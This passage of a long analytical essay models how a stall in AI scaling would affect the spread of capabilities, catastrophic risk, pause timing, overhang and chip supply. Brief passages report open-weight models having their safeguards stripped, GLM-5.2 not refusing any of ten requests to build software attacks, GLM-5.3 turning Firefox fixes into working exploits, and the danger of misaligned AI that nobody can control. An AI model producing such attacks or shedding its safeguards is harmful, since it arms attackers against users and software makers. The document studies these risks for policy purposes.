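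All these lags come from a period of very fast growth, and the same gap in effective compute would take longer to close in a stall. When effective compute grows 15× a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold difference. At the stall rate of 1.92× a year, a follower on a fixed budget would need about 17 months to close that gap. Followers who could still raise their budgets would close it sooner. A developer spending a tenth as much as the leaders would match their spending in 3.3 years if it doubled its own every year while theirs stayed flat.

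### Matching a $1 billion training run

If the leaders keep a model closed and nobody releases an equivalent, others have to train their own. Take a model whose final training run costs $1 billion today. If algorithms improve 3.5× a year and hardware 1.49×, the cost of matching it after five years is

$1 billion / (3.5 × 1.49)^5 ≈ $0.26 million

At the stall rates of 1.37× and 1.4×, it is

$1 billion / (1.37 × 1.4)^5 ≈ $39 million

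and it takes ten years to fall to about $1.5 million. A stall would therefore slow the spread of today's capabilities a good deal. (Ten years at the faster rates would bring the cost down to $67, which is a reason not to extend those rates that far.)

The effect on dangerous AI is less simple. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that building it would take 1,000 times the effective compute of today's frontier. The table shows when different budgets for a single training run would be enough.

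| Budget for the run | Present growth | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the leaders are spending | 2.4 years | 10.6 years |
| $1 billion | 4.2 years | 10.6 years |
| $39 million | 6.1 years | 15.6 years |
| $1.5 million | 8.1 years | 20.6 years |

A stall would let more large organisations be among the first to build dangerous AI, but small groups would take longer to follow. If growth continued at its present rate, the leaders would be spending about $19 billion on a training run by the time they could build such AI, and few organisations could match that. In a stall, anyone with $1 billion could build it at the same time as the leaders, but a group with $1.5 million would be ten years behind them instead of about six.

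Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 12% to 23% of research compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers. At those shares, a developer that needs a $39 million final run would spend roughly $170 million to $325 million on research compute in total, plus salaries and data.

Compute-dependent improvements would raise the cost further, because they save less in small runs and a follower's run uses fewer operations every year as methods improve. Over five years of the stall, the number of operations falls only 4.8-fold, so the loss should be modest, but at the faster rate it falls 525-fold. If followers gained nothing from new algorithms, only cheaper hardware would help them, and matching the $1 billion run after five years would cost $186 million.

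The example also assumes that followers know the leaders' methods. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4, and Pilz and colleagues expect such secrecy to widen the gap. But secrets do leak, as researchers change jobs or work out what a rival did. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then reverse-engineer it. That fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese developers' lag behind American ones has varied from four to 14 months since 2023. If a stall made such jumps rarer, the other companies would have more time to catch up.

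### Copying and the need for chips

Trailing developers can save compute by training on a leading model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this lets a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up. The evidence is patchy but suggests that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The savings shrink as the model being trained gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a mathematics test, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers solved 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 28.9%.

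A stall would at first help followers that copy the leaders' methods. During a boom, a follower that learns a leader's method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. In a stall, the leader would advance much less during those months. But copying helps only while someone else is ahead, so followers that caught up would have to find new methods themselves, with fewer chips for experiments than the leaders have. Leaders could also stop selling access to their best models, or use them to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thinks that speeding up research this way could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed fixed.

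Even a successful follower like Moonshot still depends heavily on chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if American restrictions cut it off completely from Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

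How far capabilities spread would depend on what caused the stall. After a crash, bankrupt owners would sell chips cheaply, and more developers could afford them. If governments limited the supply of chips instead, the leaders might keep most of the existing stock, and followers would have trouble affording any.

### More developers and more time to prepare

Each additional developer is another possible source of misuse or accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer able to build dangerous AI has an independent 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. With N developers, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is

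1 − 0.999^N

If each developer independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the annual risk would be 0.3% with three developers and 26% with 300. If better defences cut each developer's chance to 0.01%, 300 developers would still pose a risk of about 3% a year, ten times that of three developers without those defences. Real developers differ, and a single malicious one could matter more than a hundred careful ones, but more developers make it more likely that at least one is malicious or careless.

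Agreeing to pause would also get harder. If a few companies control the most capable models, they can agree to stop when they find something dangerous. Pilz and colleagues think such a pause is likely to work only while few actors have the capability, because the access effect gradually gives it to others who never agreed to stop. Verification would then have to cover many more sites.

Open-weight releases make some of this spread irreversible, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and those people can remove its safeguards. Often they hardly need to, as GLM-5.2 did not refuse in any of CAISI's ten tests of building working attacks on software. Price is not much of a barrier either. AISI calculates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less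 far than the other two.

AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. If a four-month lag became 17 months, defenders would have about four times as long. The leaders' advantage in quality would shrink as others caught up, but those with more chips could still run more copies of their models for defence.

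People disagree about whether defenders would use the time well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. A longer lag would help the hospital most because it adapts slowly.

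Some preparation has to become routine, however long a stall lasts. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A stall would not remove that delay, so software makers would have to deliver their fixes faster.

Biology may favour attackers more. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. The better defences against such attacks are physical, such as controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Governments could put these in place during a stall without further progress in AI.

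Wider access would also make it harder for one company or state to use a large lead in AI to dominate the rest. This benefit would probably come before the worst of the misuse risk, because large rivals could catch up years before small groups could. It would be only partial, because early leaders might keep their customers and economies of scale after losing their technical edge, and even a slight edge can be worth a great deal in a direct contest such as financial trading.

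The balance is worst if dangerous AI is misaligned and nobody knows how to control it. The first developer could not safely use such a system for defence, and choosing not to deploy it would protect nobody once others could build their own. The extra time would then help only if researchers used it to learn how to control these systems, or governments used it to stop people from building them.

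## Whether later arrival is safer

The Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) makes the postponement argument that if scaling slowed, superintelligence would probably arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, which means "delay, not cancellation". But its title implies that the extra years are valuable. A stall merely postpones catastrophe if superintelligence is just as dangerous when it arrives later.

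The overall risk is a sum over all the years in which dangerous AI might arrive:

P(catastrophe) = sum over years t of P(arrival in year t) × P(catastrophe if arrival is in year t)

A stall moves arrival to later years, so it lowers the sum if the second probability falls over time.

Suppose each year brings a 3% chance of a lasting solution, either a technical way to control advanced AI or a political arrangement that stops people from building it unsafely. The chance of still having no solution after n years is 0.97^n, so a ten-year delay would cut the risk by about 26% and a thirty-year delay by about 60%. A 20% risk would fall to about 15% after ten years or 8% after thirty. If nobody learned anything during the delay, the risk would stay at 20%.

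The 3% is invented, and nobody knows whether a solution exists. The second row of the table assumes the yearly chance is equally likely to be 6% or zero, which also averages 3% at the start.

| Yearly chance of a lasting solution | Risk removed in 10 years | Risk removed in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 60% |
| Even odds of 6% or zero | 23% | 42% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% |

Long delays do worse in the second row because each year without a solution makes it more likely that there is none to find.

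Delay can also make the technology more dangerous when it arrives, for instance because more developers could build it by then. If the risk in a world without a solution grew by 3.1% a year, that growth would cancel the whole benefit of the 3% yearly chance of finding one.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and that they must use the time wisely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He has a commercial interest in the idea that a careful company can build AI safely, but anyone who expects a delay to help must also believe that the risk can change.

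### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the effect of learning from the effect of time itself. The model covers the stretch from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. During that stretch, the danger in any month is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The *state hazard*, h, is the monthly danger of using a system of a given capability. The *step hazard*, k, is the danger of each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Both usually rise with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

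During a pause, speed is zero, so only the state hazard remains. If compute is fixed and nobody learns anything, the developer later resumes the path it would have followed without the pause. The pause then adds risk equal to its length multiplied by the state hazard, without reducing the risk that follows.

If compute keeps growing during the pause, the developer resumes with more of it and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Risk falls if

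exposure saved after resuming > exposure while waiting

In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with nothing learned during it, adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard (H) and later subtracts 0.201, which lowers the risk to about 70%. The increase and the reduction are equal if the pause begins in month 12.8. A later pause raises the risk because the system in use during the pause is already dangerous. A pause would also raise the risk if every level of capability were equally dangerous, since development would take longer.

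This benefit would mostly disappear in a scaling stall, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever happens. A stall is closer to another case in the paper, in which a rule cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7%. Development then takes 30 months instead of 18, and the risk rises by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. If safety research works and a quarter of compute is reserved for it, the same rule lowers the risk by 15 to 71 points, depending on how Gan assumes the research works. The risk therefore depends much more on what people learn than on how fast they pass through the dangerous levels.

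How much safety researchers would learn is an input to Gan's model. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose that figure so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 75% and 40% come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them only as an example. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%.

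Faster catch-up adds risk if monthly hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. Gan assumes that doubling the speed doubles the monthly step hazard, which leaves the total step hazard unchanged because the passage takes half as long. Suppose instead that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard. If state and step hazard each made up half of the original total, state hazard would fall from 50% to 25% of that total and step hazard would rise from 50% to 100%, so the new total would be 25% higher.

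### Overhang

An *overhang* is a store of unused hardware or ideas that builds up during a halt and allows a fast catch-up afterwards. People who worry about an overhang prefer steady progress, because a sudden jump would leave researchers little time to study each new generation of AI and everyone else little time to adapt. On this view, a halt could delay advanced AI but make its arrival more dangerous.

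AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused a steady trend, and progress then quickly returned to the trend because some important input had improved during the pause. It found no good example.

The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to the old trend. The graph for optical cables has the right shape, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three improvements at once. Prohibition in the United States is another possible test, because alcohol production continued abroad and industry improved at home. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended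 than before it began, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. The land speed record fits this objection, because jet engines improved during the pause in record-breaking to meet demand from air forces and airlines, and record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market. But chip orders for AI now fund much of the development of better chips, AI's main input, so a halt that reduced those orders would also slow chip improvement.

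*Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends this reply to the other things AI development needs. A halt would reduce demand for chip factories, research and supporting software, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missed work has to happen in sequence, so developers could not do it all at once when the halt ended. The essay adds that catching up is harmful only if it takes much less time than the dangerous period would have taken without a halt. If that period would have lasted two years, catching up would be harmful only if it took a matter of months.

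A commenter on the essay calculated that a three-year pause would instead end in a 32,000-fold jump in the size of training runs, because hardware and algorithms would each improve 64-fold and companies would be willing to spend eight times as much. The hardware figure assumes a fourfold gain every year, but price-performance has been growing by only 1.4× a year. The table shows the same calculation with the rates used earlier for present growth and for a stall.

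| Growth over three years | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter's pause | 64× | 64× | 8× | about 32,000× |
| Pause, with present rates for hardware and algorithms | 2.7× | 27× | 8× | about 590× |
| Spending stall | 2.7× | 2.6× | 1× | about 7× |
| No pause | 2.7× | 27× | 45× | about 3,400× |

A sudden 590-fold jump would still be alarming, but it would leave AI behind where it would have been without the pause. It would also require algorithms to improve at full speed while nobody trains larger models.

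Whether a halt makes later AI safer depends heavily on what caused it. If large training runs were banned, customers would still pay for other uses of chips. Companies could keep buying hardware and testing ideas in small models, then put everything into one huge run when the ban ended. One commenter thought such a ban would leave 90% of this overhang problem in place. AI Impacts doubts that such bans usually end with no restrictions left. For example, American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them the next year under strict guidelines.

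In a spending stall, developers still train the best models they can afford. They use cheaper chips and better methods as these arrive, so little unused potential for progress builds up. But bankrupt companies might leave chips idle, and researchers might find methods that show their full value only in training runs too large for anyone to fund. Either could allow a short burst of progress when investors returned.

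A shortage of data could create a larger overhang. If companies kept buying chips to serve customers while training made little progress for lack of text, a new method that learned from less data could use all those chips at once. Of the four kinds of stall, this one most resembles the ban that people who worry about overhang have in mind.

### What researchers could do with the time

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that safety researchers achieve little without capable models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they relied on theory, philosophical arguments and occasional toy experiments. The essay says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of this work, has since admitted that its efforts failed.

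That history is a good argument against having paused in 2015, but a weaker one against a stall now. Researchers would still have models that can write software and prove theorems. They could spend years learning how these models work inside, testing ways to monitor them and finding out why training sometimes gives them goals nobody intended. But they could not check whether the same methods work on much stronger systems, which might behave differently.

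In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks this last kind of work is the most valuable. He expects safety research to progress moderately until artificial general intelligence exists, then very rapidly for some weeks or months once researchers can examine the real system. Progress might stay fast for about another year before slowing. He therefore prefers to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly before wide deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". AI Futures Project also considers time later in AI development more valuable, because smarter AI systems could help with both safety research and government. A stall today would come at a stage that both consider less useful.

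In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start, with compute moved from capability research to safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Even then, starting in month 9 leaves a risk of 27%, against 30% for starting at once. Pausing early works well in this model because most early safety research still protects against later systems. If none of it did, Bostrom would be right to save the pause for the end.

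A scaling stall would not move any compute to safety, however. A company short of money might cut safety research before the work that brings in customers. AI Futures Project points out that some safety research needs a lot of compute, as does running AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Under Gan's illustrative assumptions, halving the compute for safety slows learning by only 15%, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Losing safety researchers could do more damage. AI Impacts expects students to avoid a field they think is going nowhere and experienced people to leave it. Safety researchers would have the same reasons to leave.

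Complacency could waste more of the delay than budget cuts would. Bostrom argues that a pause can backfire if it comes too early, because people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. He also expects people who warned of danger to lose credibility if no catastrophe follows. A failed boom could have the same effect, since many people would conclude that the technology had never been as powerful as its makers claimed. If the yearly chance of a lasting solution then fell from 3% to 1%, a ten-year delay would remove about 10% of the risk instead of 26%. At the old rate, a 10% reduction would take a little over three years.

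### Passing laws after a crash

Some campaigners think a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI, because companies that had lost their investors would have less money for lobbying and the press would have turned against them. Artists, workers, environmentalists and opponents of disinformation already have complaints about AI, and together they might win rules that none of them could win during a boom. The measures campaigners hope for include limits on compute, bans on collecting data without permission, stronger protection for workers and legal liability for harmful products.

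AI Impacts suggests that such rules may last because governments find it easier to pass regulations than to repeal them, and an industry weakened by a ban has less influence to fight it. A law passed during the slump could therefore still apply when investment returned, which is when it would matter most for catastrophic risk.

But the campaigners concede that laws aimed at the most extreme dangers would be harder to pass, because the public would no longer believe that very powerful AI was coming. Limits on compute would directly restrain a later boom, but rules on copyright or working conditions would raise costs without necessarily making AI safer, and Bostrom worries that this kind of regulation can displace real work on the risks. A government facing a recession might also prefer to rescue the industry. Political pressure can also come before a crash, since fear of new limits on data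 centres contributed to the autumn's sell-off.

So a crash is an opportunity mainly for people who have prepared for it. They would need a draft law that other groups could support for their own reasons and that would still limit dangerous AI after the recovery. Whether such limits could last for decades is a separate question.

### What waiting costs and gains

Delay has some value even if nobody uses the time well. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone when it arrives. A ten-year delay would then give each person now alive nearly two more years of life on average. This is 20% of ten years, minus a little because some people would die of other causes first.

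Bostrom sets against this the people who would die while waiting for a technology that could have saved them. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence went well, he argues, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Launching superintelligence at once would therefore lengthen their lives, compared with never launching it, if

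(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

For a choice about timing, his model implies that waiting longer is worthwhile as long as

present risk > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards and r the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. He sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. If the risk falls by 3% a year, the threshold is about 44%. Someone who puts the present risk at 20% should launch at once, while a risk of 50% justifies waiting about four years and one of 80% about twenty.

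The figure for m₀ is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by assuming 40 years of remaining life and an equal chance of dying each year, but most people alive today are young and will die much later. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate the threshold falls from 44% to about 18%, so a risk of 20% would justify some delay. The death rate would rise as people aged, so the correction matters less for delays of several decades.

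The larger objection is that the calculation counts only people alive now. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, instead weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity's survival. If the only cost of waiting is a yearly chance b that something else destroys humanity, the best time to launch is when

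risk from AI = b / (b + r)

If b is an invented 0.1% a year and the AI risk again falls by 3% a year, humanity should wait until that risk is about 3%, which takes about 60 years from a starting risk of 20%. Under Bostrom's original figures, the best choice for the same starting risk is no delay. The answers differ because so few people alive today would benefit from a 60-year wait, while future generations would gain from it without being harmed by the delay.

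A scaling stall would be less harmful than having no AI, because doctors and scientists would keep the systems they already have. Bostrom thinks these systems would be slow to reduce deaths, since new treatments have to go through long clinical trials. But if medicine did slow ageing during a stall, far fewer people would die while waiting. He calculates that if people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than ten years do now.

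## Unplanned stalls that could last for decades

A stall can delay dangerous AI for decades only if it blocks every route to more capable systems. Developers could spend more, buy cheaper chips, find better algorithms or make fuller use of existing machines. Epoch AI put the largest training run at about 2.5% of installed capacity, so a project that used a quarter of the world's chips could train with ten times as much compute even if no one made new chips.

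A route can stay partly open without defeating the stall. What matters is the most that all four can add together:

spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency × share of existing chips < gap

The gap in the earlier example was 1,000×. If each of the four routes could add at most a factor of five, the total would be 5⁴ = 625×, and dangerous AI would stay out of reach. If each could add a factor of six, the total would be 6⁴ = 1,296×, which is enough to close the gap.

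### A ceiling on both chips and algorithms

Chips might approach their physical limits and algorithmic gains might fade before AI reaches a dangerous level. Hardware progress is easier to predict than algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the energy efficiency of computing doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years since. At the later rate, ordinary chips would reach the paper's central estimate of their efficiency limit around 2044. Prices could stop falling sooner. If hardware equal to an H100 never cost less than $1,000, a dollar would buy at most about 12 times as much computing as it does with Nvidia's GB300.

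Even that leaves room for large gains. If the five biggest spenders raised their $828 billion a year tenfold, to about 7% of world output, and one project used a quarter of all chips, the total gain would be 12 × 10 × 10 = 1,200×, even without better algorithms. Investors would probably refuse to pay that much for a technology that had nearly stopped improving, so this stall depends partly on their losing interest. If spending only kept pace with an economy growing 3% a year, it would rise by a factor of 2.4 in thirty years.

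Good evidence that chips and algorithms had both hit a ceiling would have to show three things. The price of a chip operation in a fixed number format would stay flat over several chip generations while manufacturers kept paying for research. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability would stop falling, even though researchers had plenty of chips and were trying approaches other than language models. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would also stay flat when developers used ten times more compute.

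A slowdown on benchmarks alone would show much less. Scores cannot rise above 100%, and small gains near the top can matter a lot. A model that gets 98% of steps right finishes a 100-step job without error 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), while one that gets 99% right does so 37% of the time. Scores can also level off because money ran short or because one kind of model reached its limit, and neither would rule out progress by another route.

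A true double ceiling could last indefinitely. It would end if engineers made a different kind of chip practical or somebody found a much better method, and nobody could predict when that would happen.

### Losing Taiwan's factories

A war could cut off new chips within days. TSMC makes around 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. TSMC also has about 95% of the market for advanced packaging, according to yam News' *AI命脈掌握在台灣！《紐時》揭台積電先進封裝獨霸95％ 美對台依賴達空前* (2026).

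TSMC's site in Arizona would replace only part of this. Handel Jones, who runs a chip-industry research firm, told The New York Times that the site makes about 30,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips). Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month. Arizona's chips also have to go to Taiwan for packaging, though TSMC aims to package them locally by 2029.

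Estimates of the time to recover differ widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that rivals would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month estimate is for the ability to make chips like TSMC's, while the 15-year estimate is for the volume of production, which also depends on machine tools and thousands of experienced engineers. The 15-year estimate was made before TSMC's Arizona plant produced any chips, so it may be too long. But the Stimson Center, an American think tank, expects the United States to need decades to match the advantages of Taiwan's chip industry.

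Arizona's history suggests something in between. TSMC announced the project in 2020, and its first factory was still increasing production in July 2026 after five years of construction (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The second was due to receive its equipment by the end of this year and the third next September. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the site will eventually have 12 plants, at least two of them for packaging. If the other ten each matched the first one's output, they would make about as many wafers as Taiwan's advanced factories do now. They would take longer to reach that output if a war cut them off from Taiwanese engineers and suppliers.

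If a blockade left the factories standing, a settlement could end it much faster. The forum post also warns that Taiwan's production might become a bargaining chip, with the United States loosening its export controls in return for peace. When the post appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post describes the first figure as a bit high, and neither figure appears to include blockades.

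Distant wars can also threaten the chip supply. In March, Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026) described fears that fighting in the Middle East would cut off chipmaking materials and raise Taiwan's power costs. TSMC still made a record profit in the third quarter, so a stall would require a much worse disruption.

### How long installed chips last

Losing the supply of new chips stops the world's stock from growing, but the chips already in data centres keep working. They can support further progress for years or for decades, depending on how quickly they fail.

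Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the chips' useful life at one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that claim to a screenshot on Twitter, apparently from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour for their opinions. He points out that Google has said some of its eight-year-old AI chips were still running at full load. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which first went on sale in 2020.

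The best data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 of its older chips, of which 4,220 (22%) failed. That is roughly 3.5% a year if all of them ran for the whole period. Cooling made a large difference, and over 95% of chips in the coolest part of each cabinet survived three years.

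Modern AI chips use more power and may fail faster. Extrapolating from a 54-day training run at Meta, Shilov estimates that about 9% of H100s fail each year. That estimate is based on faults that interrupted training, not all of which destroy a chip.

Owners usually replace chips before they fail. Epoch AI found that, among recent designs, the median time from a chip's release to its last use in training a frontier model was 3.9 years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre with limited power earns more by using it on newer, more efficient chips. Owners would not have this reason to replace working chips if there were no newer ones to buy.

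The table shows what would happen if all production stopped. It uses the same research equation and values as the earlier example of a freeze. Effective compute rises at first because algorithms improve faster than chips fail. Later it falls, because researchers have fewer and fewer chips for experiments. Its peak is

((1 + R)² / 4R)^2.5

where R is the former growth rate of experimental compute (3× a year) divided by the rate at which chips fail, with both rates logarithmic.

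| Chips that fail each year | Chips left after 10 years | Peak effective compute | Time to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | no limit | never peaks |
| 3.5%, as on Titan | 70% | 190× | 46 years |
| 9%, from Meta's run | 39% | 22× | 16 years |
| A third, close to the short-life claim | 2% | 1.8× | 2 years |

If no chips fail, a 1,000× gap closes in about 33 years. At either of the measured failure rates, it never closes unless somebody gathers a much larger share of the remaining chips into one project. A tenfold gap closes in about five years even if 9% of chips fail annually. The calculation leaves out AI researchers, who could make better use of the remaining chips.

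Losing Taiwan would be milder than losing all chip production. Chips less than a year old provide about 60% of the computing power in use, and Jones puts Arizona at 10–12% of TSMC's output. If AI kept its present share of that output and somebody could package the chips, Arizona would replace 6–7% of the computing power each year, a little less than the 9% that might fail. The total would shrink slowly until new factories opened. A government could raise the replacement rate by giving AI chips priority over phone chips.

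### Would stopping all chip production buy only a few years?

One commenter in the 2026 LessWrong discussion of the American data-centre bill thought that even ending all processor production worldwide would stretch the time until dangerous AI by only 1.3 to 3 times, or a few years at most, because enough silicon already exists to produce "overwhelmingly superhuman AI". The commenter added that this AI might still have odd weaknesses.

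The lower end of that range, a stretch of 1.3, looks too low at the growth rates used so far. Effective compute now grows 15× a year, of which algorithms contribute 3×. If algorithms kept that pace and nothing else grew, progress would take log 15 / log 3 = 2.5 times as long. Fewer experiments and failing chips would slow it further. At a 9% failure rate, closing a tenfold gap would take about six times as long as it would today, but still only five years. For the stretch to be just 1.3, algorithms would have to supply more than three-quarters of present progress, about twice their estimated share.

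The commenter could still be right if, as Byrnes thinks, what's missing is an idea that researchers can find and test on today's machines. So the end of chip production could delay the danger for decades only if dangerous AI needs far more effective compute than developers have now.

### Depression and industrial collapse

A war over Taiwan would also damage the wider economy. Vision of Humanity, which publishes research on the costs of conflict, estimates that a Chinese blockade would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year. A 2022 report for the American chip industry, summarised by Finviz, warned that output could fall by 11% in the United States and 16% in China.

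Even a deep depression would probably leave the stock of AI chips growing at first. If purchases halved, new chips would still add about 30% to the stock in the following year, far more than failures would remove. Purchases would have to fall by about 85% before the stock began to shrink, and they would have to stay low for a very long time for a stall to last decades. American output fell by more than a quarter after 1929 but passed its old level before the end of the 1930s. A similar slump might delay AI by several years, and governments might keep paying for military systems throughout.

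A broader collapse of industry, for example after a nuclear war, could block every route to further AI progress. Data centres would lose power, and researchers would have more urgent work. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, describes how much chipmaking depends on large-scale industry. One factory may need about 60 megawatts of power and 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water. If every chip factory were gone, engineers would still know how to make advanced chips but could make them only by hand in small batches. The essay also notes that chip progress has never been tested this way, because the main chipmaking countries have had no major war since the 1950s.

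This would delay AI, but it would itself be a catastrophe that might kill hundreds of millions of people. The survivors would be unable to study how to make AI safe. Recovery could take decades, and they might then rebuild the chip industry and face the same danger knowing little more than before.

### Investors and researchers lose interest

AI could also disappoint investors for so long that money and talent move elsewhere. Investors returned after past AI winters, but if they don't this time, more spending can no longer drive progress. Chips and algorithms would still improve, though more slowly, because phones, games and scientific computing would still pay for better chips and some academics would keep working on algorithms.

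Goedecke expects owners short of money to keep using their existing chips profitably for six years or longer. Land, power and cooling make up 30–50% of a data centre's cost and outlast the chips, so a later investor could refit an old site for much less than a new one would cost.

As training costs fall, more people can afford to build dangerous AI, so a stall caused by disappointment lasts only if more people share that disappointment. Suppose dangerous AI would take a $1 trillion training run today. If the cost falls by the earlier stall rate of 1.92× a year, the run would cost about $1.5 billion in ten years and $2.2 million in twenty, which a university department or a rich enthusiast could afford. If the loss of AI funding slowed the decline to 1.38× a year, the run would still cost only about $1.6 billion after twenty years and $64 million after thirty.

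Something like this happened with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Its makers trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games, benefiting from decades of chip progress that had mostly served other customers.

Disappointment with AI could therefore delay catastrophic risk by a decade or two, but a longer delay would require chips or algorithms to stop improving as well. A discovery, a state project or one determined backer could end the stall.

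### Which routes each scenario closes

Industrial collapse is the only scenario here that closes all four routes by itself. The other scenarios would have to occur together, or dangerous AI would have to be much further away than a 1,000× gap.

| Scenario | More spending | Cheaper chips | Better algorithms | Existing chips | Likely length | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double ceiling | Open unless investors lose interest | Closed | Closed | Open, up to about 40× | Indefinite | New kind of chip or method |
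| Loss of Taiwan's factories | Mostly closed, with few chips to buy | Closed at first | Slower | Open, slowly shrinking | 2 to 15 years | Settlement or new factories |
| Long depression | Partly closed | Slower | Slower | Open | About a decade | Economic recovery |
| Industrial collapse | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed without power | Decades | Rebuilding |
| Lasting disappointment | Closed | Slower | Slower | Open, ageing | One or two decades | Discovery, state project or falling costs |

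## Bans and agreements that could hold for decades

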